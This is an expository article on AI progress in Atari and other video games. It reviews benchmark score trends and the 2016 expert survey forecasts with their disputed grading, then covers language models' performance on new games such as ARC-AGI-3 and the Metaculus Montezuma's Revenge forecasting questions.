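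In January 2017, Brundage warned that scores would eventually level off because tests allow a fixed amount of time per game, but he did not work out at what score. Low maximum scores in games such as Pong do not fully explain a plateau near 2,000%, since the median human world record is about 4,400% on the same scale. However, people set many of those records in games that lasted much longer than the tests allow.

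Research aims also changed. Some researchers concentrated on the last few games below the human baseline, which hardly affect the median, and others on learning from two hours of play. Many newer papers report the interquartile mean instead of the median. The median may therefore have plateaued as much because researchers lost interest in it as because it was hard to raise, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

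## What did surveyed researchers expect in 2016, and were they right?

In May and June 2016, shortly after Brundage drew his first trend lines, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, and three colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. Eight of the tasks involved games. Two of these were about Atari, and the other six were about Angry Birds, Go, StarCraft, poker, learning a randomly chosen computer game and explaining a program's moves. Several people have since graded the answers, and they disagree about whether AI has done one of the Atari tasks.

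### The respondents and the tasks

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded. Most worked at universities. The invitation did not mention the subject, so people with strong views about the future of AI had no special reason to reply. Those who did not reply had more citations on average (about 4,500 against 2,700) and had been in the field longer, but Grace and colleagues consider these differences small.

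Each respondent saw four of the 32 tasks, picked at random, so the people who answered about Atari had not necessarily worked on learning from games. Respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording of the Atari, random game and Angry Birds tasks:

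| Task | Wording |
|---|---|
| All Atari games | "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge" |
| Half of the games in 20 minutes | Beat human novices at half of the Atari games with just 20 minutes of practice, also with "no game specific knowledge" |
| Random game | "Play a randomly selected computer game, including difficult ones", and do it "about as well as a human novice" after "less than 10 minutes of game time" |
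| Angry Birds | "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" |

The human standard ranges from novices to professional testers to the best players in the world. In the random game task, the system may train on other games beforehand. The descriptions of the two Atari tasks don't specify whether that is allowed. In Angry Birds, the player uses a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. Programs compete at the game in a contest at IJCAI, an AI conference.

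Some tasks came with notes on the state of the art. For the 20-minute task, respondents read that DQN beat professional testers in 47% of the games but needed hundreds of hours of play. For the first task, they read that Frostbite requires planning and had been difficult for DQN.

### Two wordings, two sets of answers

Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The table shows the median answers to each version of the question and a figure that Grace and colleagues calculated from both.

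| Task | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years | Years until a 50% chance, both versions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Atari games | 5, 10, 15 | 50%, 60%, 92.5% | 8.8 |
| Half of the games in 20 minutes | 2, 5, 10 | 40%, 75%, 95% | 6.6 |
| Random game | 5, 10, 15 | 25%, 50%, 80% | 12.4 |
| Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | 90%, 95%, 99.5% | 3 |

The researchers' forecasts depended on how the question was worded. Both groups gave an even chance of beating the testers at all Atari games within ten years, but the first group gave a 90% chance within 15 years, while the second gave only 60% within 20. The gap was larger for the 20-minute task, where the forecast chance of success within ten years was 90% in one version and 40% in the other.

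By Grace's (2017) count, the median respondent thought 28 of the 32 tasks were at least as likely as not to be achieved within ten years when asked for years, but only 16 when asked for probabilities. AI Impacts says that asking for probabilities consistently produces later forecasts, but Patrick Levermore, who graded the survey in 2023, found exceptions. Of the ten tasks he checked, asking for probabilities produced later forecasts for five, the same forecast for three and earlier forecasts for two.

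Very few people answered each version. For the all-Atari task, 19 people answered one and 20 answered the other, according to Grace. With 20 answers, the usual 95% confidence interval for a median runs from the sixth-lowest answer to the sixth-highest, which can cover many years when people disagree. The answers also look like round guesses. In the version that asked for years, the median estimate for an even chance was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks, including transcribing speech, assembling any Lego set and beating the fastest runners in a five-kilometer race.

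The forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. For the all-Atari task, the averaged curve reaches 50% after 8.8 years, in early 2025. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, got late 2033 from the same survey. They took the medians of the gamma distribution's two parameters, shape and scale, separately and drew a single curve from them.

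That curve may not resemble any researcher's opinion. The mean of a gamma distribution is its shape times its scale. Suppose three researchers' distributions have shapes of 2, 6 and 6 and scales of 4, 1 and 4, which put their average dates 8, 6 and 24 years away. The median shape is 6 and the median scale is 4, so the combined average is 24 years, as late as the most pessimistic of the three. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because earlier research had found that it produces more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. But for this task, the choice of method moves the date by more than eight years. The plain median of ten years, or mid-2026, is easier to interpret, and the answers to both versions of the question support it.

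### Grace's case that Agent57 did the first task

DeepMind presented Agent57 in March 2020, less than four years after the survey. On 1 April, Grace argued that Agent57's success in all 57 games had probably settled the all-Atari question, and she went through four possible objections.

She first considered the human scores that Agent57 had to beat. For the 49 games in DeepMind's 2015 article, they came from a professional game tester, as the task required. She was less sure where the scores for the other eight games came from, but she assumed a similar standard because DeepMind used the same term for all of them. She had doubts about the tester's skill, but the task did not require a top player.

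She thought Agent57 met the condition about game-specific knowledge under the likely meanings of that phrase, but said she did not know the technical details well.

The third objection was that 57 games are not "all Atari games". The Atari 2600 alone has hundreds of games, and Atari made other consoles too. Grace guessed that respondents had been thinking of the 57 standard games, or at most all Atari 2600 games. She also thought a laboratory could probably extend this success to the remaining Atari 2600 games with less than a year of extra work, because most of the 57 are a random sample.

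Finally, she considered whether the result might have a hidden flaw. She knew of none, but suggested waiting a few weeks to see whether anyone found one.

Grace concluded that the task was more likely than not already feasible. If so, it became feasible about six years before the median date, and before 2021, by which the median respondent had given it only a 10% chance. She warned, however, that the 10% figure came from just 19 people. Since a task counts as feasible up to a year before someone completes it, the true date could be 2019.

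Later evidence supports her fourth point. Agent57 only narrowly beat the human baseline in Skiing, which left some doubt about that game, but in 2022 MEME also passed the baseline in all 57 games. Her third point still depends on extrapolating from 57 games to several hundred.

Zhang and colleagues also counted Agent57 as having met the milestone, though their opinion is not fully independent because two of them had worked on the 2016 survey.

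### Levermore's opposite verdict

Levermore (2023), writing for the research organization Rethink Priorities, graded all 32 tasks as of February 2023. He counted ten as achieved, and the 22 he counted as not achieved included Angry Birds, the random game and both Atari tasks. The AI Impacts website published both his verdict on the Atari task and Grace's, in separate articles.

Levermore explains his individual verdicts in a separate appendix. His article does not mention Agent57, and the readers who commented on a forum copy, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, discussed whether ChatGPT could write a high school essay that earns high marks. But his general rule explains how he and Grace could reach opposite conclusions.

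He counted a task as feasible only if a system had done it and someone had announced the result publicly. To allow for the year of work in the definition, he checked forecasts for the first five and a half years after the survey against what had happened after six and a half. Agent57 came out well within that period, so timing can't explain his verdict.

The difference probably comes from applying this rule to the phrase "all Atari games". If "all" means the 57 standard games, Agent57 did the task, and both graders should have marked it as achieved. If "all" means every Atari game, Agent57 has not publicly done the task and fails Levermore's rule. The task can still meet the survey's definition, which depends only on what a laboratory could do within a year. Levermore acknowledges that his rule is stricter than the definition and probably leads him to count too few tasks as achieved.

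A stricter human standard could also lead to a negative verdict. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander's magazine article about the survey, lists the same four tasks as unachieved, but it summarizes the first as beating "the best human Atari players", which is much harder than beating professional testers. By that standard the article is right about that task, since the best documented count of games in which an agent has beaten the human world record is 24 of the 57.

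Grace's reading fits the survey better. Respondents had to judge feasibility, and the notes beside the two Atari tasks compared DQN's results with those of DeepMind's tester, which suggested the standard set of games. Grace herself says her verdict is only probable, and people who take "all" literally can reasonably object to it.

### What the verdict does to the Brier score

Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the median forecasts on all 32 tasks, somewhat better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. He used only the answers given as a number of years, and rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that respondents had been asked about, except that he rounded forecasts below 10% up to 10%. The median forecast for the all-Atari task was a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten, so it counts as 10% after five and a half years.

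| Task | Probability after 5.5 years, rounded | Squared error if not achieved | Squared error if achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Atari games | 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Half of the games in 20 minutes | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Random game | 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Angry Birds | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If none of the four tasks has been achieved, the experts' average score on them is 0.13, which is quite good. If Agent57 counts, that average rises to 0.33, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The score for all 32 tasks rises from 0.21 to 0.24, so this one decision removes most of the experts' advantage over someone who always answers 50%.

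Levermore's own correction shows the same sensitivity. His score rose from 0.19 to 0.21 when he changed his mind about two tasks: beating the best players at StarCraft and explaining a program's moves in a game. The StarCraft forecast counted as 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the task was achieved, so the whole change came from the task of explaining moves.

Levermore also tested whether the experts had been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. Lengthening all their forecast timelines by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to about 0.27, and shortening them by the same factor worsened it to 0.29. Shuffling the forecasts randomly among the tasks gave 0.31. Counting Agent57 would not change these comparisons much, because the Atari forecast still rounds to 10% with the longer and shorter timelines, so both scores would rise by 0.025, as the original score would.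 His finding that the experts' dates were about right on average is therefore more robust than the score itself.

He gives other reasons for caution. His verdicts are partly subjective, and his 90% confidence interval for the number of achieved tasks runs from 7 to 15. The rounding lowers most of the probabilities. He also notes that people who forecast well over a few years may not do so over several decades, and says he wrote the article quickly, as a blog post.

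The rounding doesn't always worsen the experts' scores, though. For Angry Birds, they gave a 50% chance that the task would be feasible within four years and a 90% chance within six, so a straight line between the two gives 80% at five and a half years. If the task was not feasible by then, the squared error is 0.64, compared with 0.25 in Levermore's calculation.

Levermore concluded that AI had progressed more slowly in game playing than the experts predicted. His conclusion depends partly on the disputed verdict. Progress on the first Atari task was probably much faster than the experts expected, and the strongest evidence for his conclusion comes from the 20-minute task and Angry Birds.

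### Half of the games after 20 minutes

The median respondent expected this task to be feasible by mid-2021. No result from the low-data research shows that it was. The Atari 100k benchmark allows more than five times as much play, and even then EfficientZero beat the human baseline in only 14 of its 26 games, which exclude most of the hard ones. Half of the standard set would be 29 of 57 games. SimPLe performed poorly after about 22 minutes of play.

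The human standard in this task is lower than DeepMind's baseline because it refers to novices. How much lower depends on whether the novices also get 20 minutes to practice, which the wording doesn't specify. If they do, the difference may be small, since novices can reach the tester's level in that time in some games. If they don't, the task is much easier, but even then EfficientZero does not always win. In Frostbite, it scored lower after two hours of play than novices averaged in their first game.

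Levermore and Alexander therefore had good reason to mark this task as unachieved in 2023. The first group's 90% date, mid-2026, has now passed too. Methods that do not train a network have not achieved the task either. Weng's coding agent had a median score of 32% of the human baseline after a million steps, or more than four hours of play.

The respondents were also more optimistic than Dorner's 11-month doubling trend. On that trend, algorithms would match DQN's median score with 20 minutes of play in 2025, four years after the respondents' date. That score is roughly the level the task requires, because DQN beat the testers in slightly less than half of the games.

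However, the definition of "feasible" makes it difficult to conclude firmly that the task is not feasible. Researchers have put most of their effort into the two-hour test, and a large laboratory might do much better at 20 minutes if it tried for a year. The lack of a successful system only makes it less likely that the task is feasible.

### A random game and Angry Birds

The random game task has the shortest practice time and the widest choice of games. But the system can train on other games first, so the task mainly tests whether it can apply what it learned to a new game. Agent57's results are not evidence that a system can do this, because it trained separately on each game.

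Levermore and Alexander both considered the task unachieved in 2023. This does not show the respondents were wrong, because their median date was 2026 in one version of the question and 2036 in the other. Properly judging whether a system has achieved the task would require a list of games to draw from, which the survey does not provide. The list matters because computer games include both Atari games and modern strategy games, and a system that can quickly learn a random Atari game might fail at a random modern strategy game.

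Respondents considered Angry Birds the easiest task, and their forecast for it was their clearest mistake. Their median dates for a program to beat the best human players were 2020 for a 50% chance and 2022 for a 90% chance. In 2023, Alexander listed it as the only one of the 32 tasks to miss its 90% date. It is unclear whether a program has beaten the best players since then.

It is not quite certain that even the Angry Birds forecast was wrong. No program had publicly met the standard, but one of the richest laboratories might have been able to build one within a year. Laboratories had more reason to work on Atari, a standard test for learning methods, than on a contest for a single game. Anyone who accepts Grace's inference about hundreds of untested Atari games should at least consider a similar argument for Angry Birds. That argument is weaker, though, because no Angry Birds system had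 done anything comparable to beating the human baseline in all 57 Atari games.

### How the forecasts changed in later surveys

Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers again, mostly in September and October 2019. They asked when a system would achieve each task and the result would be public, which is easier to check than when the task becomes feasible. The 296 respondents whose forecasts they used gave an even chance that a system would beat the testers at all Atari games by 2024. Agent57 appeared about half a year after most of them answered.

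Combining the 2016 answers in the same way gives a date of late 2033. The forecast moved almost ten years closer in just over three years, even though the new question set a stricter condition. Researchers had noticed the progress on Atari but still expected the last few games to take much longer than they did. The date for Angry Birds, however, moved later, from 2020 to 2022.

AI Impacts repeated its own survey in 2022 with the same questions and 738 respondents. Alexander compares the median dates for an even chance:

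| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Years ahead in 2016 | Years ahead in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | 10 | 5 |
| Half of the games in 20 minutes | 2021 | 2027 | 5 | 5 |
| Random game | 2026 | 2032 | 10 | 10 |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | 4 | 2 |

In 2022, researchers expected the 20-minute task and the random game to be exactly as many years away as they had in 2016. Alexander suggests that people often choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible task, and give the same number whenever they are asked. Across all 32 tasks, the median predicted date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, about halfway between staying the same date and staying the same number of years away.

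The all-Atari date is the strangest of the four because, if Grace is right, the 2022 respondents expected the task to take five more years when it had already been feasible for at least two. They made the same kind of mistake about winning the World Series of Poker, for which their median forecast was 2027. Alexander considers that task achieved in 2019, when a program called Pluribus beat elite players.

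Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about a task AI could already do, and so looked for a harder interpretation. Alexander tested this explanation using ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the 2022 survey. According to the people who judged the results for him, ChatGPT achieved five tasks that AI had not yet achieved at the time of the survey. The median forecasts for those tasks ranged from four to ten years, so respondents also misjudged tasks that AI could not yet do.

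He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks and the actual order. Levermore was more confident in the 2016 respondents' sense of which tasks were easier, because shuffling their forecasts made the Brier score much worse.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) presents the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The questions were nearly identical to those in the earlier surveys, but respondents expected AI to achieve most of the specific tasks sooner than the 2022 respondents had, and some much sooner.

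*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is AI Impacts' account of the fourth survey. The researchers answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article in Portfolio, reports when each survey's respondents expected an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people: 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. Researchers have grown more optimistic about AI in general, but these figures don't cover when they now expect a system to learn an Atari game in 20 minutes.

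## Can a general-purpose model play a game it was not trained on?

Agent57 uses the same method for every game, but it needs a new network and billions of frames of practice for each one. The random game task in the 2016 survey required a system that could train on other games first and then learn a new one in less than ten minutes. Some researchers have tried to build such a system by training a single network on many games at once. Others have used language models, which companies build mainly to answer questions and write code, to choose the moves.

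### One network for many games

Several groups have trained a single network to play many Atari games, according to the survey *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning by Transformer* (2022). One well-known example is DeepMind's Gato, described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). Gato learned 604 tasks with one set of weights, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Its developers converted screens, words, button presses and arm movements into sequences of numbers, called tokens, and trained the network on recordings to predict the words and actions. Gato plays a game by predicting the next button press from the preceding screens and button presses.

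In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained a network entirely on recorded Atari play. With one set of weights, it played up to 46 games at close to human level. Larger versions played better and adapted faster to new games.

However, both systems had to train further on a new game before they could play it, a step known as fine-tuning. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains that a language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its input, but a few examples of a video game did not fit in Gato's input. After fine-tuning, Gato usually did better on a new task than a network trained only for that task. In the Atari game Boxing, though, the specialized network did better, so Gato's training on hundreds of other tasks gave it no advantage there.

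### How a language model plays

A language model can try a new game without being retrained. It has no experience of playing, but its training text describes keys, ladders and enemies, and often the game itself. Similar prior knowledge gave people much of their initial advantage in the experiments by Dubey and colleagues. To play, the model needs a harness, a program that turns the game into messages the model can answer and turns its answers into moves.

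*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly simple harness for 20 Atari games. The harness pauses the game and sends the model the current screen, the rules and the function of each button. It also sends clips of the last three turns, and of the last three in which the model scored or lost a life. The model writes a short thought and a list of one to ten actions. The harness then resumes the game, carries out the actions at ten per second, and pauses again. Thirty seconds of play contain 300 actions, so the model has to answer at least 30 times.

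Other harnesses give more help. The one in *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) has separate modules for perception, memory and reasoning, which researchers can switch on or off to find out which abilities a model lacks.

Small details of a harness can change the score. In Breakout, the player has to press a button to serve a new ball after losing one. Fu and colleagues normally tell the model in words when it has lost a life. Without that message, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, sometimes waited for a new ball instead of serving one, and its average score fell from 2.3 to 1.5. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same with or without it.

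More memory does not always help either. Gemini 2.5 Flash did nothing in 49% of its turns in the second half of each Breakout run when the harness sent it the complete history of the game, compared with less than 1% when the harness sent only a few clips. A published score therefore reflects the harness as well as the model.

### Early failures

The first results were poor. Fu and colleagues credit Atari-GPT, a 2024 project, with showing that language models could play Atari games at all. They also report that most models made little progress on VideoGameBench, a 2025 test that used much more complex commercial games.

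*GVGAI-LLM* (2025) removed the need for vision by describing more than 100 games to the models in text. Its co-author Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, was interviewed for NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* After updating a seven-year-old game benchmark for language models, he said of the models, "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them."

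One informal test shows how a model could understand a game and still get stuck. In whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blogger built a much simpler version of Montezuma's Revenge for Operator, an early OpenAI agent that controls a web browser. Operator figured out how to use a grappling tool that the instructions barely explained. But it kept leaving the ladder because it could not see that it was slowly moving up. It finished the game only after the blogger told it to keep pressing the button.

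The best scores from this period come from *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026). The study used a language model to write simplified versions of 100 popular games from Steam and Apple's App Store, then compared seven models with 106 people. Each person played ten of the games for two minutes each. The models also got two minutes of game time per game, but the harness paused the game every second, and the models could keep notes.

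The best model scored 8.5% on a scale where the median person scores 100% in each game. This is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. Ying and colleagues count any score below 1% as 1%. A model that scored 1% in 35 games and 27% in the other 65 would have a geometric mean of 8.5% but an ordinary mean of about 18%. The real results looked much like this, with the models making almost no progress in 30 to 40 of the games and usually scoring between 10% and 30% of the human level in the rest. They did worst in games that depend on memory, planning or working out unstated rules.

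### Togelius's argument

In early 2026, Togelius and his colleagues argued that these failures were to be expected. According to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, they find a different weakness in each main approach. Reinforcement learning produces specialized programs that fail after minor changes to their game, as the experiments with altered Atari games also showed. Planning programs such as those for chess need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games do not provide. Language models learn from text, so they have little experience of how a game responds to actions, and they lack a good way to build up knowledge over many hours of play.

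Togelius and colleagues do not accept a language model's success in a famous game as a counterexample, because such a model often relies on tools made for that game, which interpret the screen, manage memory and carry out moves. Without the tools, its performance drops sharply. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes them as writing that if a language model faces a game it has not seen, "the result is almost certain failure."

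Togelius and colleagues propose a much harder test than Atari. A system would have to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store, without earlier training on it, after about as much playing time as a person needs, which may be tens of hours for a skilled player. Popular Science mentions a possible step in this direction, DeepMind's SIMA 2, which uses a Gemini model to reason about 3D games, including some it did not train on. Togelius and colleagues think such systems still have a long way to go.

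AI GameStore supports their argument, since it draws on the same two stores and even the best models did badly. But two minutes of play only tests how well a model does when it first encounters a game, and the tested models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the strongest.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of 135 small turn-based games released in March 2026, is a better test of the claim about unseen games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but isn't told the controls or the goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games, and they made only 25 of the games public.

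The score depends on how many actions a player takes to complete each level:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions and a model takes 20, it scores 25%. A model that takes fewer actions than the human figure can score slightly more than 100% on a level, but never on a whole game. Official runs stop when a model has used five times the human figure, so a completed level scores at least 4%. Only actions in the game count, so thinking time does not affect the score.

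Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15 and the last for 5/15. A model that completes only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as a human on each, gets 25% × 6/15 = 10% for that game.

The foundation set the human figure by having ten members of the public try each game and taking roughly the median number of actions among those who completed a level, so people who gave up do not affect it. At least two of the ten completed each game, which is all the foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. A typical person would probably fail some of them.

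At release, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. If every game has five levels, a model could get that score by completing the first level as efficiently as a person in about four of the 55 test games and failing everywhere else. (The figures first published in March were slightly different. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the top score, 0.37%. The 0.50% comes from a revision in April, which also describes a more lenient human standard.)

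These results were consistent with Togelius's view, as was an early experiment with harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that lets a model write code to search its own record of the game. In a version of one public game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In another game, the score was 0.0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that harnesses designed around known games do not carry over to new ones, and kept them off its official leaderboard.

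### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

Scores then rose quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed 7.8% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.9% for Astra. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reported 62.7% for Astra on the same hidden games. The difference comes from how much the model can retain from one turn to the next.

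In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra writes its own notes, and only those notes carry over to later turns. If it works out what a switch does but doesn't write that down, it may have to work it out again. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the record when the record gets too long.

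The two best scores also come from different settings for how much Astra reasons before it answers. The full results make a fairer comparison possible:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly matters with the Provider Adapter but matters a lot with the Standard harness, where even the maximum does not make up for the lost memory.

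ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, so Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with those of other models. The 99.9% is a better measure of what Astra can do with the features its users would normally have. OpenAI notes that its harness changes two settings and was not designed for ARC-AGI-3. Researchers developed the Duke harness, by contrast, on ARC-AGI-3 games. But OpenAI's table still exaggerates Astra's lead if the other models lacked similar memory features.

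With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even after they learned to solve the games. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

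So a language model is no longer almost certain to fail at any game it has not seen. Astra may have trained on the public games or on imitations of them, and the foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. But the foundation designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones, so memorization is unlikely to explain a score near 100%.

No model has yet passed Togelius's test. ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and a definite end, and people finish most of them within minutes. A top game on Steam may take tens of hours and have no single goal. Smaller systems also score far below Astra. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, where a program gets one graphics chip, nine hours and no access to outside models. The competition uses a separate set of hidden games, so this score is not directly comparable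 with Astra's.

### Games that do not wait

Nothing moves in ARC-AGI-3 until the player acts. The designers chose this format to test reasoning rather than reflexes, so a model could take an hour over every move without losing a point. Neither of Astra's scores measures whether it could return a ball in Pong at normal speed.

Other tests suggest that a general-purpose model would be far too slow. The models in AI GameStore took 12 to 18 times as long as people to play. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes an enthusiast's experiment with Portal, a 3D puzzle game. The game was paused while Astra computed its next move, and only about two of the 24 hours were action. Astra received the character's position as well as screenshots. Portal is also famous, so Astra's training data probably included a good deal about its puzzles.

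Pausing the game solves only part of the problem. In AtariBench, which appeared after Astra but tested slightly older models, the game always waits for the model, yet the models still played badly. The table shows the average scores of four models in four of the 20 games, one from each of Fu and colleagues' genres (shooter, action, sports and maze).

| Game | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
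|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Raid | 255 | 300 | 218 | 225 |
| Breakout | 2.3 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Fishing Derby | −9.0 | −7.2 | −8.0 | −8.4 |
| Pac-Man | 18.0 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 31.6 |

The newer models did better in Breakout, but there is no clear trend in the other games. Fu and colleagues also tested conventional agents, each trained on a single game, in the 16 games for which such agents were publicly available. These agents came first in 14. There are no comparable human scores, because the human baseline comes from games of up to five minutes and these runs are stated to last 30 seconds. Each run may contain only 15 seconds of play at normal speed, since Fu and colleagues assume 30 frames a second and the console draws 60.

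Much of the difficulty lies in seeing how things move. Fu and colleagues tested 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting on short sequences of screens. Accuracy on questions about motion ranged from only 47% to 74%, even though some of these questions had just two possible answers. In one Breakout run, Gemini 3.1 Pro said the ball was moving down and to the right when it was moving down and to the left, then moved the paddle right five times. Extra reasoning doesn't correct such an error, because the model bases its plan on a mistaken description of the game. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on the motion questions fell from 69% to 60%.

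Newer models may see motion better. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Fu and colleagues used to judge the other models' mistakes, answered 93% of the same motion questions correctly, but they did not have it play the games. AtariBench also does not include Astra, whose run of Montezuma's Revenge matters mainly for a dispute among forecasters.

A model can avoid the delay by writing a program that plays for it, as coding agents have done for Atari games. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) tested 13 models on this in a set of simple games. The score combined reading the screen, using the controls and playing well. The models averaged 0.155, and the best reached 0.265. The main weakness was turning what the program read from the screen into good decisions.

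No one appears to have published scores for a 2026 general-purpose model that plays Atari games directly at normal speed. In Assault, an enemy shot can hit the player about 0.2 seconds after it appears, so a model would have to detect the shot, choose a move and send it within that time.

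## Has a general system met the Montezuma's Revenge test used by forecasters?

In the best-known forecasting question about an Atari game, users of the prediction website Metaculus estimate the date of the first "weakly general AI". Metaculus still lists the question as open. One condition is that the system can learn Montezuma's Revenge, and a model that needs a pause before every move can still count. In September 2026, Joey Krug posted a video of GPT-6 Astra playing the game through level 3. Earlier language models had made little progress in it. But the condition is about exploring rooms rather than clearing levels, and the question has three other conditions that are unrelated to games.

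### Two questions about the game alone

Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017) drew 90 forecasters. When it closed to new forecasts in August 2018, their estimate was June 2019.

Whether the forecasters were right depends on whether "competency" means beating the average human score or finishing the game. Two systems beat the average human score in 2018, and Go-Explore finished the game that November, when Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) announced the first results in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*. The best earlier system had finished the first level in only one of ten tries. Choe Lab's *[Uber][Stanley] Go-Explore solves Montezumas Revenge* (2018) quotes the announcement's claim that Go-Explore reliably finished all three unique levels and once reached level 159. The levels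 after the third are nearly identical to it.

By either standard, AI became competent at least half a year before the forecasters expected, but later than Brundage, who had expected a high score by the end of 2017. However, Metaculus had not resolved the question by November 2025 and had scheduled its resolution for January 2030. This may be because the question limits how much a system can play. The terms for weakly general AI mention a "closely-related question" right after a 100-hour limit. If they mean the Montezuma's Revenge question, neither 2018 system would qualify, because both needed far more play.

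Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a much tighter limit of less than 30 minutes of play, or 108,000 frames. At the usual rate, that allows 27,000 decisions, about a quarter of what Atari 100k allows. Even MEME needed 77 days of play per game. About 60 people have made forecasts, and Metaculus had not resolved this question by November 2025 either. The median forecast at that time was 29 April 2026, which has since passed.

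### What "weakly general AI" has to do

The third question has attracted about 1,800 forecasters. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened it on Metaculus in January 2020. A single system has to be able to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the kind used for the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
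- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd questions, which ask what a pronoun refers to (in "The cup did not fit in the box because it was too small", "it" is the box)
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT's mathematics section, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn Montezuma's Revenge from "just visual inputs and standard controls" and explore all 24 rooms, using the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play

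The system also has to be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays. A developer can't bundle a chess-style game player with a chatbot and count them as one system.

Either a direct demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developers can resolve the question. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The official date is then the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, so a vote in 2027 could produce a date in 2026.

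Many people think Montezuma's Revenge is the only one of the four tests that AI has yet to pass. The blogger whybyfire, who tested OpenAI's Operator, wrote that AI had mastered the other three long ago. Blockchain News reports that Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that leading models had already met several of the conditions.

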